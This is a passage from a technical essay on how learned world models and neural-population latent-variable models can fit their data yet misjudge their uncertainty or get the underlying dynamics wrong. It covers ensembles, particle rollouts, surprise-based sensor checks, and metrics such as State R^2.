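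The rollouts also predicted too much reward. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions are often ones where the agent performs well, because a trained agent spends much of its time in such regions. The overestimate may also arise because the agent learned its behaviour from the model's predicted rewards, which favours actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

The evidence for the drift itself is qualitative, consisting of two-dimensional plots of the latent space, and Berger and colleagues describe what they see there as observations rather than definitive findings. The position errors depend on a decoder that they trained to read body positions from the latent state. The decoder gave accurate positions when observations kept arriving, so a poor decoder alone wouldn't explain the results. But it may be less accurate on latent states that occur only in long rollouts.

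A selection effect could also account for some of the fall in disagreement. The researchers chose the unfamiliar starts because disagreement was high there, and a noisy score picked for being extreme tends to be less extreme the next time. Selection can't explain the familiar starts, where disagreement stayed low as the error grew, and I think this is the stronger half of the result.

### The right order and the wrong size

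Ensembles can do better when a model predicts measured quantities directly. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published world model that forecasts a four-legged robot's own body measurements. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, disagreement among the ensemble's members had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error. Disagreement ranked the errors better than counting how many steps ahead the forecast was.

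The size of the disagreement was badly wrong. If it were the standard deviation of a calibrated bell curve, about 68% of errors would fall within it. At one step 16% did, and over 100 steps only 4.6%. (The model's makers use disagreement as a penalty during training and don't claim that it gives calibrated intervals.)

Singh attributes part of the shortfall to the design. Each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they can disagree only about what the shared part of the network passes on. The published code also averages their predictions after every step and feeds the average back to all five, which keeps differences between them from building up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within the stated range rose from 4.6% to 33%.

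Each predictor also outputs a variance of its own, which is meant to capture randomness in the world. It had shrunk almost to nothing, for a simple reason. Training draws a random value from the predicted bell curve and penalises its squared distance from the true value $y$. On average, that penalty is

$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted mean and $\sigma$ the predicted standard deviation. Whatever the mean, the penalty is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero. The tiny variance says nothing about how random the robot's surroundings are.

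For some purposes, uncertainty only needs to rank errors correctly. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar robot model and stops a rollout when disagreement passes a fixed threshold. This can work if disagreement rises with error, even if its scale is wrong. In the rollouts that Berger and colleagues studied, however, disagreement fell back to ordinary levels, so a rollout that stayed below the threshold for its first few steps would probably have continued however wrong it became.

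### Several imagined futures at once

One possible response is to carry several latent hypotheses through a rollout instead of a single sample. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) does this with a Dreamer variant that learned to escape from three pursuers in a simple game. A nearby pursuer switches at random between chasing the agent and cutting it off. A single Gaussian may average these two futures into one that never happens, while separate particles can follow each future.

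The average score was −8.79 with two particles and −9.21 for the best version with one, where a perfect score is 0. Returns also varied less with two particles. The improvement of 0.42, or about 4.5%, is weak evidence because the scores had standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.68 across five seeds, although two particles did better in four of the five. Four particles scored −9.43. Wong suggests that two were enough because the pursuers had two strategies, but the four-particle version also used longer rollouts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of particles.

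The more ambitious versions failed badly, with average scores of about −27 and −54. A particle filter weights each particle by how well it fits the new reading, but there are no new readings in imagination, so Wong kept the particles with the highest predicted value plus a bonus for ensemble disagreement. The ensemble members soon made nearly identical predictions, so the bonus did little, and the value estimates favoured unrealistically good futures. Even if the method had worked, the surviving particles would not have been a sample from the belief, because they were selected for promising outcomes.

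The game was also fully observable, so it didn't test whether particles can track a hidden state. Other researchers keep the weighting step by using particles while real observations arrive. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model to propose the rules of an environment and a particle filter to test whether those rules can explain the observations so far.

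### Surprise as an innovation test

While observations arrive, a recurrent state-space model has a ready-made measure of surprise, the KL divergence between its posterior and its prior. It is large when the image changes the latent state a lot. For a Kalman filter that measures a single hidden number directly, the same quantity is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\Big( K\,(\mathrm{NIS} - 1) - \log(1 - K) \Big)$$

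where $K$ is the gain and NIS is the normalised innovation squared. For a fixed gain, surprise is therefore an innovation test on a different scale. In the random walk with a gain of 0.5, an ordinary NIS of 1 gives a surprise of 0.35 nats, and an NIS of 16 gives 4.1.

Surprise depends on the gain in the formula, which is a weakness. With a gain of 0.01, an NIS of 16 gives a surprise of only 0.08 nats, because the filter hardly changes its estimate in response to the reading. Surprise will likewise be low when a learned model has come to ignore some part of the image and that part is wrong. The normal level of surprise also depends on training settings. In the third version of Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues switched off the penalty on this divergence whenever it fell below 1 nat, so training does not push it any lower. Users have to set alarm thresholds from normal data because there is no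 chi-squared table for them.

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) found that surprise rose as they added more noise to the images in simulated driving and robot tasks. They rejected faulty sensors by looking for the combination that gave the least surprise. In the driving tests they corrupted up to five sensors at once, always leaving at least one intact, and their agent generally coped better than the alternatives.

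A rule that minimises surprise favours sensors that agree with the model. This is sensible when a sensor has failed, but not when the model is wrong. For example, if somebody kicks the cart, the position reading is surprising but correct. A failed sensor can also give surprising readings, so surprise alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

Other monitors are closer to the classical test. *PATCH* (2026) scores how improbable each region of a robot's camera view is under a predicted bell curve, and tries to discount changes caused by the robot's own movement. *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation* (2026) uses a learned model that keeps an explicit covariance, so it can compute the NIS directly. When the test detects a change, the system widens its uncertainty to adapt. The test runs on a second copy of the model whose uncertainty is never widened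 this way, because the wider variance would make the next innovations look normal.

All of these tests can detect a sudden change, a failed sensor or a poor one-step prediction if it affects the observations. They miss the same faults as the classical innovation tests, such as a constant sensor offset. They also check predictions only one step ahead, so a model can pass at every step and still drift far from the truth in a 50-step rollout.

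### Rollouts without observations

During a rollout, a world model receives no images, so it has no posterior to compare with the prior and no innovation to test. A Kalman filter has the same limitation when it runs without readings, and its growing variance is only as accurate as the model that produced it.

Zollicoffer and colleagues' method for agents with a single sensor has this problem. It rejects an image if the model's reconstruction of it is much worse than usual, and the agent then relies on its own predictions. These can gradually drift from the true state, as Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the agent realigns its memory when it next accepts an image. Until then, it has no outside check on how far it has drifted.

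Some checks need no observations because they test whether a rollout is possible. *MEND* (2026) trains a detector to flag predicted latent states that the real environment would almost never produce. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) looks for a quantity that should stay constant, as energy does in a frictionless system. In three models of such systems, the quantity stayed nearly constant while observations arrived but drifted once the model ran without them. Pulling it back to its starting value at every step reduced the error over 50 steps by about 3%, while random constraints of the same form usually made the error much worse.

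These checks can catch a rollout that breaks the rules, but not one that obeys them and is still wrong. If a cart rolls left in the model but right in reality, both trajectories may conserve energy and look ordinary. The drift that Berger and colleagues describe is especially hard to catch this way because it leads towards the states that look most familiar.

The remaining option is to measure rollout errors in advance, on recorded data where the later observations are available. Singh did this for the robot model by finding how much to enlarge the disagreement at each horizon. The factor was 6.6 at one step and 42 at 368 steps, so no single correction would have worked. With a separate factor for each horizon, about the right share of errors fell within one standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two, instead of 95%, because very large errors were too common. The corrections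 often failed on recordings that retrained versions of the model had never seen. A correction that holds on average can also fail in rare, safety-critical cases, an example given in *Towards Safe World Models*.

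## Models of brain recordings that fit the data but get the dynamics wrong

Neuroscientists face a harder version of the same problem. Electrodes can record the electrical pulses, or spikes, of hundreds of neurons at once, and researchers fit latent-variable models to these recordings to find out how a brain area computes. They then interpret the fitted model. For example, they may interpret a fixed point, a state in which the model's activity comes to rest, as a stored memory. But they have no simulator to give them the brain's true state, and the recorded area also receives unmeasured signals from other areas.

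Most of these models are state-space models with learned parts:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, u_t), \qquad n_t = g(z_t)$$

The function $f$ gives the dynamics of the latent state $z_t$ under outside input $u_t$. A decoder $g$, which neuroscientists usually call a readout, turns the state into a firing rate for each neuron, and spikes then occur at random at that rate. The models usually estimate the state from the whole recording, including later spikes, so they are smoothers rather than filters.

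In *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) provide synthetic recordings for testing such models. They train a recurrent network on a known task, treat its internal activity as the firing rates of simulated neurons, and generate random spikes from those rates. A researcher can then fit a model to the spikes and compare it with the original network. The five tasks range from remembering three bits to moving a simulated arm with six muscles.

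### Three ways to get one bit wrong

Their simplest illustration is a circuit that remembers the sign of the last input pulse. A minimal version has a state of $-1$ or $1$ and the rule

$$z_{t+1} = \mathrm{sign}(z_t + 2u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is $1$ or $-1$ during a pulse and 0 otherwise. Without a pulse the state stays where it is, so the circuit has two fixed points. From $-1$, a positive pulse gives $\mathrm{sign}(-1+2) = 1$, and a later negative pulse gives $\mathrm{sign}(1-2) = -1$.

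A fitted model can miss a real feature. For example, it may learn the switch up but not the switch down. Its predicted firing rates are then wrong after negative pulses, so an ordinary prediction test would detect the error.

A model can also have a feature that the circuit lacks. For example, it could have a second latent number that is 0 until the bit has switched on and then off, and 1 from then on. If the decoder ignores this number, the predictions are perfect, but the model's state after the bit switches off differs from its state at the start. An analyst would conclude that the circuit has more memory states than it does.

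The third failure arises when the model must also infer its inputs. For example, the rule $z_{t+1} = \hat{u}_t$ has no memory, but it reproduces the states and firing rates exactly if the inferred input $\hat{u}_t$ is $1$ at every step after a positive pulse and $-1$ at every step after a negative one. In this model, all the memory is in some other brain area that supplies the input. Versteeg and colleagues call this dynamical misattribution. The recording can't rule out such a model, because a steady signal from another area could hold the state in place.

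### Scoring the fitted models

The toolkit has separate scores for reconstruction (the first two rows of the table), simplicity (the next two rows) and the accuracy of inferred inputs. "Linear prediction" here can include a constant term.

| Metric | What it measures | Needs the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate $R^2$ | How well predicted firing rates match the true ones | Yes |
| Co-smoothing | How much better than a constant average rate the model predicts the spikes of neurons withheld from it, in bits per spike | No |
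| State $R^2$ | How well a linear prediction from the true state matches the model's state | Yes |
| Cycle-consistency | How well a linear prediction from the model's own firing rates matches its state | No |
| Input $R^2$ | How well a linear prediction from the inferred inputs matches the true inputs | Yes |

State $R^2$ measures how much of the variance in the model's state is explained by the true state, whereas a probe predicts the true state from the model's state. A probe would score 1 on the model with the invented number, because that model's state also contains the true bit. If the invented number varies as much as the bit and is uncorrelated with it, the true state explains only half the variance of the model's state, so State $R^2$ is 0.5. State $R^2$ isn't enough alone either, since a model that tracked only one bit out of three would score 1.

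The model without memory passes both tests, with a Rate $R^2$ and a State $R^2$ of 1. Only its Input $R^2$ is low. If pulses arrive on average once every 20 steps and are equally likely to be positive or negative, the model's inferred inputs explain 5% of the variance in the true inputs.

In one demonstration, Versteeg and colleagues fitted 35 models to the three-bit task, five at each of seven sizes from 2 to 64 latent dimensions, and gave them the true inputs. The smallest models underfitted. Larger ones reconstructed the firing rates well, but simplicity declined steadily with size. Co-smoothing closely tracked Rate $R^2$, and cycle-consistency closely tracked State $R^2$. This is encouraging because researchers can compute co-smoothing and cycle-consistency on real recordings.

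In a second task, the model with the best reconstruction was one of the most misleading about the mechanism. The original network remembered a stimulus by shifting the timing of an oscillation relative to a reference signal. As the fitted models grew, Rate $R^2$ rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while State $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Despite a State $R^2$ of 0.92, the latent states suggested a different mechanism, in which the two stimuli produce different levels of activity instead of different timing.

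When the inputs were unknown, the tests used LFADS, which has one network for the dynamics and another, the controller, that infers the inputs. A penalty limits the controller. With a weak penalty, the model's latent activity was almost identical to the true latent activity, but the fitted dynamics had none of the relevant fixed points. A stronger penalty improved the inferred inputs until the model began to underfit. Many models that inferred the inputs poorly still scored well on both co-smoothing and cycle-consistency, and the toolkit has no way to score inferred inputs when the true ones are unknown.

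### Why prediction can favour invented features

Invented features are a serious problem because they can improve predictions on held-out data, as earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found. Choosing the model that predicts best therefore selects for them.

Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath introduced State $R^2$ in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022). They simulated spikes from three-variable chaotic systems and fitted two kinds of model. One used a GRU, a standard recurrent network whose capacity grows only with its number of latent dimensions. The other used a neural ODE, in which a separate network of any size computes how fast the latent state changes. On the Arneodo system, the GRU needed ten dimensions to reconstruct the data as well as the neural ODE did with three. The GRU's State $R^2$ never exceeded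 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the three-dimensional neural ODE.

The neural ODE did not solve the problem of choosing the number of dimensions, however. On data from the Lorenz system, models with five and ten dimensions predicted held-out spikes substantially better than those with the correct three. The researchers suggest that the extra dimensions let the model correct for small errors in its estimate of the starting state, which grow quickly in a chaotic system. That would mean the invented features compensate for these errors.

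In the follow-up, *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023), Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues attribute the problem to the decoder. A latent variable that the decoder ignores can still influence variables it uses, so the model can benefit from the ignored variable without decoding it into firing rates. They compared a linear decoder, an ordinary neural network and a network designed to be approximately injective, so that any change in the latent state changes the predicted rates. They tested 75 models, covering every combination of the three decoders, five sizes and five random starts.

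The simulated neurons responded nonlinearly to a three-dimensional state. The linear decoder's State $R^2$ averaged 0.70. With the correct three dimensions, the ordinary network reached 0.89 and the injective decoder 0.93. As the researchers added dimensions, the ordinary network's score fell rapidly while the injective decoder's stayed high. In a separate test on linearly responding neurons, models with linear decoders predicted best when they had more than three dimensions, but about six dimensions of the ten-dimensional models had no effect on the predicted rates.

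On recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, the injective model with ten dimensions scored 0.333 bits per spike, compared with 0.287 for a linear decoder with 25. A version of LFADS with 100 dimensions scored higher than both. Nobody knows the true dynamics of the recorded activity, so we can't tell from the scores which model is closest to them.

### Checks without the truth

An injective decoder, or a high cycle-consistency score, rules out latent variables that have no effect on the predictions. A model can still meet either condition with an invented feature by giving it a tiny effect on the firing rates. The 2023 paper therefore also tested whether the latent state could be recovered after adding noise to the rates.

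I think the more serious objection is that the check can also reject real features. In a correct model of the cart on its rail, the decoder outputs only position, so velocity has no effect on the current reading. If position and velocity have equal variance and are uncorrelated, cycle-consistency is 0.5, the same as for the invented feature in the one-bit model. The check assumes that one moment's activity reveals the whole state, which is more plausible for a hundred neurons than for one position sensor.

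The decoder's noise model can be wrong too. In *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*, Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated neurons whose spikes came in bursts or had enforced gaps between them, which violates the usual assumption that spikes occur independently given the rate. Their method, which needs no explicit noise model, recovered the dynamics better than a comparable method that had one.

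Another approach is to train many models and see what they share. In *When predict can also explain*, Dabholkar and Barak (2024) generated data from a hidden Markov model that cycles through four states, then trained 400 hidden Markov models with 4 to 15 states on that data. All 400 predicted withheld neurons well. The true state was easy to recover from every trained model, but many also contained extra states and transitions that the true model could not account for.

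They propose two checks. The first is to predict each model's latent state from the latent states of the other models that predict well, because a model with few extra dynamics should be easy to predict. The second is to freeze the model and fit a new decoder for unseen neurons from only a few trials. If a model has split one true state into two, each copy gets half the data, which roughly doubles the squared error of its estimated firing probability. Among the models with nearly optimal predictions, those that did well with six trials also had the fewest extra dynamics. For models of real recordings, the two checks tended to agree.

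Genkin and Engel (2020) trained models on simulated data in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*. The models first learned the true dynamics and then added spurious features, while their score on held-out data hardly changed. Because the held-out data were also noisy, the best-scoring model was only sometimes right. Genkin and Engel therefore compare models of equal complexity fitted to separate samples and keep the features that recur. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* uses this method on real recordings.

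Agreement between models can't reveal an error they all make. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that add up an input over time (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*). One holds the total in a single self-sustaining pattern of activity, called a line attractor. The other passes activity down a chain and has no self-sustaining pattern. The team fitted linear models to 5% of the neurons in each circuit, with the input known. Both fits were excellent, and both showed a line attractor, even though the chain doesn't have one. In both, one time constant was more than 64 times longer than the next.

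A circuit of two neurons shows why. Suppose each neuron's activity fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, both receive equal random noise, and neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with strength $w = 4$. A researcher who records only neuron 2 and fits a one-neuron model will, with unlimited data, find a time constant of

$$\left(1 + \frac{w^2}{2}\right) \times 10 = 90 \text{ milliseconds}$$

Fluctuations from neuron 1 make neuron 2's activity last longer, and the model can fit this only by having neuron 2 excite itself. Fitting the model to separate recordings would produce the same error each time.

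Knowledge from outside the recordings can help a model get the dynamics right. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), a model of a simulated zebrafish circuit largely missed the input from one group of neurons to another and replaced it with spurious activity inside the second group, the reverse of the one-bit model's misattribution. Once the researchers specified which connections between the groups existed, but not how strong they were, the model recovered the pattern of strengths. Experimenters can also stimulate a circuit directly, and interventional state-space models, such as that of Tolle and colleagues, make use of this.

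### World models with more data and known actions

World models usually train on far more data than a brain recording provides, so they should learn fewer spurious features from noise. In Genkin and Engel's simulations, drawing fresh data at every training step reliably recovered the true dynamics. But training on more data does not penalise a latent variable that the decoder ignores, and the error that Qian and colleagues describe persists even with unlimited recordings. A camera that captures only part of a scene could cause similar errors.

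Giving the model the robot's actions removes one source of misattribution, because the model doesn't have to infer when the robot pushed something. It still has to infer other disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a push from a person. The encoder of a recurrent state-space model can also account for changes that the dynamics should predict, much as LFADS's controller does, by correcting the latent state with every new image. Dreamer discourages this by penalizing the difference between posterior and prior. A rollout tests for it directly, because the model gets no new images.

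Even when a model's inputs are known, its dynamics can be wrong although its state can be decoded accurately. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on simulated current and voltage from a nerve cell whose true equations contain three hidden variables, called gates. In one set of tests, the experimenter set the voltage and gave it to the models as a known input. A decoder given the latent state and this voltage recovered the fastest gate with an $R^2$ above 0.99. But when the learned dynamics were translated into that gate's rate of change, they matched the true equations with an $R^2$ of only 0.11 to 0.30, depending on the model's size.

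Part of the explanation is that the command alone predicted the gate with an $R^2$ of 0.976. Fast variables also magnify small errors. If a gate relaxes with time constant $\tau$, an error $e$ in its estimated value changes the rate given by the true equations by $-e/\tau$. An error of 0.01 therefore changes the rate by 0.002 per millisecond if $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds, but by 0.1 per millisecond if $\tau$ is 0.1 milliseconds. The learned dynamics add their own errors, which may cancel this one or make it worse. The test was sound, because correct dynamics in other coordinates scored 0.97 or higher.

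Giving a model the inputs did help. Zang and colleagues compared two versions of another model, one with the commands and one without. Both recovered the gates about equally well under new conditions, with an $R^2$ of about 0.74. For the rate of change under a dictated voltage, the version with commands scored 0.63 and the one without scored −0.12.

Researchers who train world models in simulators know the true state, so they could compute State $R^2$ as well as probe scores. A low State $R^2$ could mean that the model's internal state includes something that isn't in the simulator. It could also mean that the model stores a real quantity in a nonlinear form, or that it has learned something real, such as the lighting, that the researchers left out of their list of true variables.
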